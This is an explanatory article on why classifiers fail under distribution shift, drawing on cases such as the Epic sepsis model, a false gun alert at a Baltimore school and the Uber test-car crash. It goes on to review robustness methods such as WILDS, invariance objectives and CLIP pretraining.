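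MathWorks' *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, a demonstration by the company that makes the engineering software MATLAB, shows the consequences in a simulated chemical plant. The data consist of 52 sensor and control signals, recorded every three minutes. The simulation can produce 20 different faults, but the network was trained only on normal running and 17 of the faults, leaving out numbers 3, 9 and 15. It correctly classified 99.88% of new runs from those 18 categories. When MathWorks gave it 1,500 runs with the three missing faults, it labelled all of them "fault-free".

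In a plant, "fault-free" is the most dangerous label to get wrong, because operators who trust it will do nothing. The network may have given the three faults this label because they resembled normal running more closely than any of the 17 known faults. MathWorks' second test replaced five hours of all 52 signals in a fault-free run with random noise, as a failure in the measuring system might, and the network still output "fault-free". Resemblance to normal running is a less convincing explanation for that result.

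The probabilities were more informative than the labels. When MathWorks accepted only answers with a top probability above 0.99, it kept 88% of the familiar test runs and rejected all 1,500 runs with unseen faults. But to use the probabilities this way, an operator would have to know that 98% was a low score for this network. The softmax formula doesn't determine the threshold. MathWorks found it by comparing familiar runs with examples of the missing faults, and a real plant might not have those examples.

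### Confidence far from the training data

The crack scored higher than the scratch because its line feature had a larger value, 3 instead of 2, and the logits kept growing in proportion. This widened the differences between the logits, and the softmax is very sensitive to those differences. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of e²/(e² + e + 1) = 0.67. Multiplying all three by five, to get 10, 5 and 0, raises it to 0.993, even though the order of the classes is the same and there is no new evidence about the part.

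*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this growth has no limit in a common family of networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying almost any input x by a large enough number α brings the network's confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 100%.

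The proof starts from the on-off behaviour of the units. For a fixed pattern of units that are on and off, each unit either passes its weighted sum along unchanged or contributes nothing. The whole network then reduces to a single weighted sum for each class k:

oₖ = vₖ·x + aₖ

The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides, and a straight line between any two points of a region stays inside it. There are finitely many units, so there are finitely many regions. Now start at x and move outwards by increasing α. The path is straight, so once it leaves a region it can never return, and after finitely many crossings it must stay in one region for good. From there on, the lead of the top class k over another class j is

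α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ)

The first term grows in proportion to α while the second stays fixed. The top class's lead over every other class therefore grows without limit, and its probability approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights v within a region, because the lead of one over the other would then never grow. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition. The phrase "almost any" input excludes directions in which two classes tie exactly for the lead. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, does not prevent the result, because a larger α offsets the division.

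Some classifiers instead become less confident far from their training data. Hein and colleagues also analysed networks whose logits are sums of terms, each of which shrinks as the input gets farther from one training example. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so a classifier with three classes gives each about 33%. The proof for ReLU networks also requires the logits to change linearly once the input has moved far enough in one direction, so it does not cover networks that internally rescale their features to a standard size, as the transformers behind current language models do.

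The theorem has less bearing on photographs than its title might suggest. Multiplying an image by α brightens it, and a pixel can be no brighter than white, so a real photograph cannot be multiplied by much. The ageing lamp darkens the factory's pictures, which the theorem does not cover. Hein and colleagues state this limit themselves, and they tested how much it matters. They multiplied images of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. Across four networks, the median factor ranged from 1.5 to 28, which usually gave pixel values no image could have. They then cut every pixel back to the permitted range, and for each network at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence. Bounded inputs can therefore produce the same failure, though these images were made for the purpose and a camera is unlikely to take one.

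Many unfamiliar inputs receive much lower confidence. In the factory example, the classifier would label a stray bolt with a line value of 1 and a shading value of 0.9 as scratched with only 57% confidence, because its features match two classes. Hein and colleagues measured the same tendency in real networks. One network they trained on handwritten digits averaged 99% confidence on new digits, 82% on handwritten letters and 65% on pictures of clothing. Another, trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, averaged 95% on new photographs of those classes and 80% on pictures of house numbers.

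Despite those averages, confidence scores for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap heavily. If the second network's confidence threshold were set to accept 95% of its familiar photographs, it would also accept 78% of the house numbers. Valdenegro-Toro shows a similar overlap in a network trained on digits, measuring uncertainty by how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the classes. Its outputs were nearly certain for some pictures of clothing and highly uncertain for some ordinary digits.

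## Wrong predictions by deployed classifiers in hospitals, schools and on roads

The factory's classifier would missort 400 to 600 parts a day even if every part came from the same source as its training photographs. A wrong answer after deployment is therefore weak evidence of distribution shift. Telling a shift from an ordinary error requires knowing both the training data and the inputs the system received after deployment, and scoring its answers on both by the same standard. Public accounts of failures seldom include all of this information. Hospitals come closest to providing it because their records show what happened to each patient afterwards.

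### The Epic sepsis model

About one in three patients who die in American hospitals have sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot be sure at that stage whether a patient has it. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose medical-records software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Epic fitted it to pooled records from three unnamed health care organisations. The model takes a weighted sum of items from a patient's record, converts it into a score from 0 to 100, and repeats the calculation every 15 or 20 minutes. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 or more triggered an alert to staff.

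Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63 (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients developed sepsis. It also missed two thirds of all patients who developed sepsis.

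The two figures are based on different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, thinks Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a poor definition. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria close to those of the federal health agencies. A patient could therefore count as a case under only one definition, or have a different onset time under each. This formally resembles concept shift because the relation between record and label has changed, even if the patients are the same.

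The model's measured accuracy depended heavily on when the predictions were made. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored it on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, using one definition of sepsis throughout. When they counted every prediction up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87. When they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it fell to 0.62. When they also excluded predictions made after staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood during sepsis), it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

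The probable reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, which gave it something close to a shortcut. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score. The prediction is then correct but doesn't help the doctor, who already suspected sepsis. This could happen often, because in 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had placed at least one such order before the patient met the criteria. Some of the drop may also have occurred because early predictions rest on fewer test results. Either way, the model would presumably have had the same weakness in the three organisations that supplied its training data, and not only with unfamiliar patients.

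The evidence that the mix of patients matters is better. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* compared nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient visits, and found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) applied one definition of sepsis at four health systems and found that the original model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. With the definition fixed, a spread that wide must come from the patients or from how each hospital works. The mix of patients could matter because the training data included too few very sick patients, which would be a distribution shift, or because sepsis is harder to recognise in very sick patients, whatever the training data.

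Epic's revised model, released in 2022, helps to separate these explanations because each of the four health systems retrained it on its own past patients before using it. This removes most of the mismatch between the training hospitals and the hospital in use. The AUROC rose at every site, to between 0.82 and 0.92, and training on other hospitals' patients cannot explain the remaining gap of 0.10. The two lowest-scoring systems were specialist referral centres, and the highest-scoring was a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Wong and colleagues think the model detects sepsis more easily in patients who arrive with it than in those who develop it on the ward. If so, the gap is partly due to some sites having cases that are harder to detect. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from local training, since Epic also changed the type of model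 and no site ran the revised model without local training.

A given score also meant different things at different sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use 37. With each site's threshold set this way, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best AUROC, 0.92, but 20% of its flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University, where the AUROC was 0.85. Sepsis was more than three times as common among Oregon's patients, so a flag there was more likely to be right even though the model ranked patients less accurately.

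Epic advises hospitals to disregard the score during a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, because scores vary too much at that stage to be useful. This advice is sensible, but at Michigan 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, which left them with no usable score beforehand. Wong and colleagues excluded such patients from their evaluation, so the AUROC of 0.82 does not cover them.

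A trial at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, shows how much the choice of sepsis definition alone can change a result. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the revised model on local patients from 2023 and ran it on 198,494 visits in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. They then graded the same scores under three common definitions and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94, a range nearly as wide as that across Wong and colleagues' four sites. They also checked for a week-to-week decline in performance and found none over five and a half months.

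A developer can therefore report 0.83 and a hospital 0.63 even if their patients do not differ. The effect of the wrong scores on patients is also unknown. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths, and a doctor who receives no alert may still recognise sepsis. Epic told Wong and colleagues that, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the revised model and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

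### A maternal-risk model tested on Nigerian records

The evidence that a shift in the data causes errors is stronger when researchers change only the population. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises one such study from the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies*. The researchers built a model that sorts pregnant women by risk, using age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose, temperature and three values calculated from circulatory measurements. They trained it on public datasets from Asia and tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria. The test used only records, so the model's answers did not decide anyone's care.

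The model had an AUROC of 0.964 on data like its training data and 0.865 on the Nigerian records, which many hospitals would still consider good. Its probabilities worsened more than its ranking. Expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency, rose from 4.5 percentage points to 23.4. A model can keep its ranking but lose its calibration if, for example, high-risk pregnancies are more or less common in the new place, and reweighting can correct this kind of error. Yesil reports that simple recalibration helped.

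However, the model's ranking was less reliable among the third of women with the highest blood glucose, where the AUROC was 0.581. It also labelled as high-risk two thirds of the women in this group who were not. The group has only about 127 records, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs from 0.430 to 0.732, so the ranking may have been no better than chance or may have been moderately useful.

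A version trained on a public collection from the data-sharing sites Kaggle and UCI scored 0.920 in Nigeria, while one trained on a public collection from the repository Mendeley scored 0.816. Both tests used the same Nigerian women, so the difference must come from the training data. If clinicians in Asia and Nigeria would have put the same woman in different risk groups, part of the loss is a difference in labelling, as it was with sepsis.

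### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

A classifier's refusal to make a prediction can also cause problems, as it did when Google tried out a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease that D'Amour and colleagues' networks were built to detect. Google's researchers had trained an early version on about 128,000 retinal photographs from the United States and India. The system appeared to work well in a new country when it was later tested on stored photographs from Thailand. It caught 97% of the cases that needed a specialist, while the Thai graders who normally did this work caught 74%.

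*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is an observational study of nurses using the system in 11 Thai clinics. In the first six months, nurses submitted 1,838 images and the system rejected 393 (21%) as ungradable. Its developers had designed it to reject blurred or dark images rather than risk a wrong diagnosis. But most of the clinics had no room that could be darkened, and pupils narrow in bright rooms, so less light reaches the retina. The nurses also had long queues of patients.

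The change in how people took the photographs was a covariate shift, because a dim picture of a diseased eye still shows a diseased eye. The system flagged the pictures it could not grade, as a cautious system should, but this burdened patients and nurses. A patient whose picture it refused had to see a specialist at another hospital on another day, which for some meant a long journey and lost wages. Nurses spent time retaking pictures that they believed they could read themselves. Nobody can say whether the threshold for refusing was too strict without knowing how many of the 393 refused eyes the classifier would have graded correctly.

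### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a bag of crisps. The school's cameras were connected to Omnilert's Gun Detect software, which searches images for people and for objects that resemble firearms. If the software gives an image a high enough score, an Omnilert employee reviews it before it goes to the school district. The software flagged an image of Allen, and the employee who reviewed it thought it showed a gun.

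According to a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), Omnilert's alert arrived at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two of the district's safety managers and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him, and found no weapon.

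According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that 15 people had received the notification, ten of them in the police department, and that anyone who enlarged the picture on a phone could overlook the cancellation. The principal had enlarged the picture and noticed the cancellation only after contacting the police. So the software made a mistake, Omnilert's reviewer repeated it, and the district's reviewers corrected it within two minutes, but the principal missed the correction because the notification was badly designed. Charles County, another Maryland district, sends alerts from the same software only to its security team, and told The Baltimore Banner that it had had no false positives.

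People disagree about what the software responded to. A spokesman for Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it, and added that most people would still take the object for a gun. Police showed Allen the picture, and he said it looked like a bag of crisps. The inspector general concluded that the movement, position and angle of the student's hand triggered the detection. These explanations are compatible, but they come from people looking at the picture, and what looks like a gun to a person is poor evidence of which features a network used. A better test would be to alter the bag, the light or the hand one at a time and see how the score changes.

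The evidence does not show that the crisp bag was an out-of-distribution input. A student holding a snack is an everyday sight at a school, so it lies well within the conditions the system was meant for. It may still have lain outside the training data, but Omnilert does not appear to have published the images it used. They may have included few shiny bags or few evening scenes. Or they may have included plenty of both, and this picture may have been one in which guns and other handheld objects look alike at low resolution. The mistake by Omnilert's reviewer fits that last possibility, although a reviewer who has just received a gun alert is not a neutral judge.

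Allen and three friends sued on 17 November 2026, and *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports their allegation that the software gave a 90% probability that a firearm was present. If that figure was calibrated, nine in ten alerts with the same score should show a real gun. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district over two years required a call to the police. If every real gun requires such a call, calibrated alerts at 90% could make up no more than about 1.1% of the total (0.01 divided by 0.9). Either such scores were extremely rare, or a score of 90% did not mean a 90% chance of a gun. Omnilert's scores for the other alerts would show which explanation is right.

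Matthews points out that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a second look, so the 1% figure does not prove the students' claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. The inspector general also found that Omnilert's monitoring service had already filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Together, the two figures imply that of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four needed the police. Guns at schools are rare, so even a very good detector would produce mostly false alarms. These figures do not measure how often the software missed a gun.

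Most of the lawsuit concerns how people acted. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* lists the company, the county, the school board and individual officials as defendants. The students allege that Omnilert was negligent, that the police stopped and searched them unlawfully, and that the schools had no adequate procedure for preventing an armed response to a false alert. They want damages and a court order barring the county from using such systems until it has procedures for verifying alerts and passing on cancellations. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, reports their account that eight officers arrived and handcuffed all four boys. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

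Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general found no evidence of bias. According to The Baltimore Banner, the finding was based on the fact that the software looks for objects and does not consider race or gender. This does not rule out bias, because a classifier with no input for race can still make more mistakes about some people than others, for instance if its training images contained few dark-skinned hands in poor light. Comparing false alert rates for different groups of students would test this directly.

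Omnilert also faces a complaint about the opposite error. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 alleges that the system was running but failed to spot the gunman's pistol, and that the company had not adequately disclosed how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and the weapon's visibility. A written operational design domain would specify all of these conditions.

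### Everyday objects at Hempfield

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania piloted a weapons detector that uses Wi-Fi signals instead of cameras. Sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry disturb the signals, and software looks for patterns it associates with a concealed weapon. CurvePoint, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University, was still training the system during the pilot. The detector kept raising alarms over binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), and the school switched it off. The school kept its older walk-through detector and will get a refund. CurvePoint's chief executive said the school had been a test site rather than an operational deployment.

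Binders and water bottles are common in schools, and the system was collecting data from the students who carried them, so a gap in the training data is unlikely to explain the errors by itself. It seems more likely that a metal bottle and a pistol disturb radio waves in similar ways, and that the measurements contain too little information to tell them apart. The company blamed "environmental challenges", which could mean something closer to a distribution shift, since radio waves bounce differently in every building and change when someone moves a row of lockers. Nobody has published the data needed to decide between these explanations.

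The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent said the system was far below that. Even 95% would have been a poor target, because if a detector wrongly flags 5% of 1,000 unarmed students each morning, staff have 50 bags to search before lessons begin, and after a few weeks they may stop searching carefully.

### Uber's test car and a pedestrian with a bicycle

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's record in its 2019 report, one of the few public accounts of a classifier's successive outputs during a fatal error.

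The car's sensors detected the woman, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The software first labelled her a vehicle. When the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later, the label changed to "other", meaning an unknown object. Over the next few seconds it switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times, and 2.6 seconds before the impact it changed to "bicycle".

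The label changes did more harm than mislabelling alone, because the software predicted an object's path from its label and past positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It treated an object labelled "other" with no history as stationary, and might treat one labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle" as travelling along its lane. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road the whole time, but the software kept discarding the positions that would have shown this. It determined that she was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to prevent needless emergency stops.

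The safety operator was looking at a phone instead of the road. The Safety Board named this as the probable cause of the crash, and criticised Uber for weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking so that it and Uber's self-driving system would not interfere with each other. Uber suspended its tests on public roads for some months.

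Uber's training data are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many pictures of people pushing bicycles they contained. But the Safety Board did find a gap in the software's design. The software predicted that pedestrians would cross only near a marked crossing, because its designers had made no provision for people who cross elsewhere. In the scheme of Hodge and colleagues, a person crossing a city street at night was inside the operational design domain, since the car was driving there at night, but outside what the system covered. More photographs would have improved the label, but the software would still not have predicted that she would cross there, and it would still have discarded its record of her movement.

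### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

American law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In September 2025, a driverless taxi operated by Waymo, Google's sister company, stopped for such a bus in Atlanta, then drove around the front of it and along its side while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation the following month. Waymo said that the car was leaving a driveway partly blocked by the bus, and that the lights and sign were not visible from there.

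If that explanation is right, the software in the Atlanta case failed on a familiar object seen from an unfamiliar side. The explanation fits less well in Austin, Texas, where the school district counted 19 illegal passes between August and late November. Five of them came after Waymo had told the district that it had updated the software. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 cars. The company reported no injuries.

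Stopped school buses are common and the rule about them is clear, so a car approved to drive in American suburbs on weekdays must be able to handle them. Nineteen illegal passes in one city within a few months also look more like a repeated fault than a series of unusual inputs. The cars may have failed to recognise the bus, failed to recognise its signals, or stopped correctly, as the Atlanta car did at first, and then misjudged how long to wait. Only the first two are classification errors. A count of illegal passes doesn't show which fault occurred, and each needs a different remedy.

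### What case reports leave out

Every case above became known because someone saw something go wrong and complained, sued or investigated. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250*, the entry for Kenwood in a public collection of such reports, shows what information is usually available afterwards. It gives the date, the parties, three news articles and a computer-assigned category, "lack of capability or robustness", but not the number of images the software examined that evening or that year, or anything about the training data. Adding up the entries in that category would give a number of news stories, only some of which would concern unfamiliar inputs.

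Calculating a failure rate requires the number of encounters as well as the number of failures. If Waymo's cars met 200 stopped school buses in Austin during those months, 19 illegal passes is a rate of nearly 10%, and the cars should not have been near a school. If they met 20,000, the rate is about 0.1%, which might compare well with human drivers. Visible errors are also more likely to be reported. A false gun alert brings police cars and reporters, but when the software misses a gun in a rucksack that nobody opens, the error goes unrecorded.

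Unusual inputs that a system handles well are rarely recorded. If a test car slows down for a man pushing a piano across the road, no agency investigates. The recorded cases therefore don't show whether deployed classifiers fail on most unfamiliar inputs or on one in a thousand. The hospital studies are more informative because researchers evaluated the model on every eligible patient, including those it got right. But they did not mark which patients were unlike the training data, so the error rate on unfamiliar patients is unknown.

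## Training classifiers to stay accurate when the data change

Researchers can measure a classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar inputs by training it on data from some hospitals, cameras or years and testing it on data from others. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten such tests drawn from real applications, and several later studies of robustness use them.

In Camelyon17, one of the ten, a classifier decides whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour. Networks with standard training correctly classified 93.2% of new patches from the training hospitals but only 70.3% of those from another hospital, whose staining and imaging methods differed. In iWildCam, a classifier names the animal in pictures from camera traps, which are left in the wild to photograph passing animals. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and mistaken identifications, fell from 47.0 for the training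 cameras to 31.0 for new ones.

As with the sepsis model, part of such a drop may come from harder cases. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded ears are harder to pick out. To separate the two effects, Koh and colleagues tested two networks on the same images of North American wheat. A network trained on European fields scored 49.6%, while one trained on a mixture that included North American fields scored 63.3%, so the missing data account for about 14 points. The Camelyon17 figures lack this control, so part of that gap may arise because the new hospital's images are harder to classify.

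Koh and colleagues included only shifts that caused a large drop in accuracy, so WILDS cannot show how often shifts cause such drops. For example, they left out object recognition for self-driving cars in different locations because accuracy barely changed.

### More sources and altered copies

The most direct remedy is to collect data from more places, rather than just more data. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes a study of 47,279 camera-trap images from Parks Canada, covering 55 classes. The networks recognised an average of 97% of the pictures in classes with more than 1,000 training images, and 75%, with wide variation, in classes with fewer than 500. But the best network's overall accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at new ones. A fixed camera photographs the same background repeatedly, so a network can learn to associate animals with backgrounds.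 Pictures from cameras in other places weaken that association.

If developers cannot get data from new sources, they can alter the examples they have, which is called data augmentation. The factory's engineers could darken each training photograph by a random amount, keep its label, and train on both the original and the copy. A rule that works only in bright light then has a higher total loss than one that also works in dim light. The alteration must leave the correct label unchanged. If the engineers blur a photograph until a hairline scratch disappears, the part looks good but is still labelled "scratched". They must also guess which changes to expect, and darkened copies would probably do little to prepare the classifier for shinier steel.

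Augmentation works best when the artificial change resembles the real one. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that training on artificially blurred pictures improves accuracy on naturally blurry photographs. They also cite a method that increased robustness on a standard image collection but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

Image generators now allow larger alterations. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses one program to locate the main object in a picture, another to trace its outline, and a third to paint four new backgrounds around it. The new pictures keep the original label, so the background no longer predicts the class. Someone must first know that the background is misleading. Differences between microscope scanners are harder to describe to a generator, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against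 stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses real images instead. It matches patches of tissue across several scanners and stains, and trains the network to compute similar features for each match.

### Objectives that favour stable features

Developers can also change what the training procedure minimises. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from the university's AI institute, gives the example of cows photographed on grass and camels on sand, from which a model may learn that any animal on grass is a cow. If the pictures come from several sources, and grass predicts cows better in some than in others, the procedure can favour cues that work equally well in all of them. One way is to add a penalty to the average loss:

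total = average loss + λ × (disagreement between sources)

The number λ sets how much the disagreement counts. CORAL measures disagreement by comparing the averages of the network's features, and how those features vary together, between sources. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features for which the best final weighted sum differs between sources, as it would for grass. Group DRO uses no penalty and minimises the loss of the group that currently has the highest loss, rather than the average loss.

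Koh and colleagues compared all three with standard training. The scores below are for data from the shifted source, except for satellite images and online comments, where they are for the worst-performing region or group.

| Test | Standard | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour patches, new hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Camera traps, new cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
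| Satellite images, later years | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

The methods clearly helped only with the comments. There the training data already contained every group, with labels that identified each comment's group membership, so the task was to make accuracy more even across known groups rather than to handle a new one. Even 70.0% is far below the 92.2% that standard training achieved over all comments. The tumour scores varied by six to eight points between repeated runs, so the order of the methods in that row is uncertain.

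Making features look alike across sources can do harm. If one source has mostly cows and another mostly camels, matching their features removes part of the difference between cows and camels. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) adds that matching often aligns the backgrounds instead of the animals. Its method uses a few unlabelled examples from the new source to train the classifier to do well across a range of plausible versions of the new data. It beat standard training by 38.9 percentage points on Waterbirds, a test in which the background misleads the classifier about the kind of bird, and by 6.6 points on coloured digits. Both tests have one strong misleading cue by design, and gains may be smaller where the cue is weak.

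### The accuracy line and its exceptions

For a time, evidence suggested that ordinary progress might do most of the work. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary data. On many tests the points fell close to a straight line after a change of scale:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

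Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose a is 1 and b is −0.5. A model with 90% ordinary accuracy is at 1.28, so its shifted accuracy is at 0.78, which converts back to 78%. Raising ordinary accuracy to 95% raises shifted accuracy to 87%, which narrows the gap from 12 percentage points to 8 without any special method.

For satellite images, the line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on changed data explained 98% of the variation between models. Simpler, older methods lay on the same line as deep networks, and more data or longer training moved a model along the line but not above it. Pretraining on other images raised models to a different line for camera-trap images, but not for satellite images. The line became a standard for judging remedies, because a remedy that only moves a model along it adds no robustness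 beyond what the model's ordinary accuracy predicts.

Miller and colleagues themselves found exceptions to this pattern. On Camelyon17, networks with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. Strong augmentation narrowed this spread but did not eliminate it. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found cases in which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on shifted data, so the model with the best ordinary test score would be a poor choice. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced such a reversal on satellite images by adding wrong labels and training until the network had memorised them. Stopping training earlier restored the usual pattern.

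Accuracy on a whole shifted test can also rise while accuracy on part of it falls. Suppose a shifted test has 600 pictures in which a misleading cue still works and 400 in which it doesn't. Network A gets 80% of the 600 and 60% of the 400, or 72% overall. Network B, which relies on the cue more, gets 90% and 50%, or 74% overall. B looks more robust although it is worse on the 400 pictures that test robustness to the cue. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used tests for such subsets and found some, which sometimes made up more than half of the shifted pictures. A deliberate search will find some by chance, but these subsets also had recognisable content in common, which is harder to explain by chance.

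*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks show a linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data because they contain no harmful change in a misleading cue. If so, some of the poor results for stable-feature methods come from tests that gave those methods little to correct. An operator who doesn't know whether the next shift will include such a change still has no strong reason to prefer stable-feature methods.

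### Broad pretraining and careful fine-tuning

A developer can start from a network that someone else has trained on a much wider range of images. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from hundreds of millions of pictures and their captions. One part converts a picture x into a list of numbers f(x), and another converts a text into a list w of the same length. Training adjusts both parts so that the dot product w·f(x) is large for a picture and its own caption, and small for a picture and a different picture's caption. To classify a picture, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the class whose text gives the largest product. This is called zero-shot classification, because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

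Fine-tuning continues a network's training on labelled pictures for one task. It usually raises accuracy on that task, but it can overwrite features that aren't needed to classify the small new collection. Some developers guard against this by averaging the network's weights from before fine-tuning, θ₀, with those from after, θ₁, using (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, with α between 0 and 1. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which such averaging greatly improved accuracy when the data shifted, while preserving it on the fine-tuning task. Another safeguard, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them.

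Corso and colleagues also compared more than 500 models. Extra training data, combining several models, and fine-tuning from large pretrained networks all raised the overall reliability score. Accuracy under shift and OOD detection were largely independent, so improving one need not improve the other. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), fine-tuning two models that take both images and text on examples with a variety of misleading cues made them more accurate on examples with cues they had not seen, but less accurate on ordinary pictures.

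### Whether web-trained models generalise to new styles

CLIP did far better on sketches and paintings than the accuracy line for older networks predicted. Researchers disagreed about why. Training on varied pictures might have produced features that carry over to new styles, or CLIP's training data from the web might already have included sketches and paintings, in which case the test images were not unfamiliar.

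Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the second explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* by removing images from a training set of about 200 million web images plus ImageNet, then retraining. For each sketch in a standard test, they found the most similar image in ImageNet and deleted every web image that resembled the sketch more closely. Removing these 8.3 million images lowered accuracy on the sketches only from 50.2% to 44.8%, whereas the line for networks trained on ImageNet alone predicted about 14%. Close matches to the test images therefore explained little of CLIP's advantage.

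But if a test picture showed a sketched dog, this procedure could leave thousands of sketched cats and chairs in the training data. Some of the same researchers later removed images by style instead. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural pictures, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They found that even the most heavily pruned collection from the 2023 study was at least 6.4% renditions, or about 11 million images.

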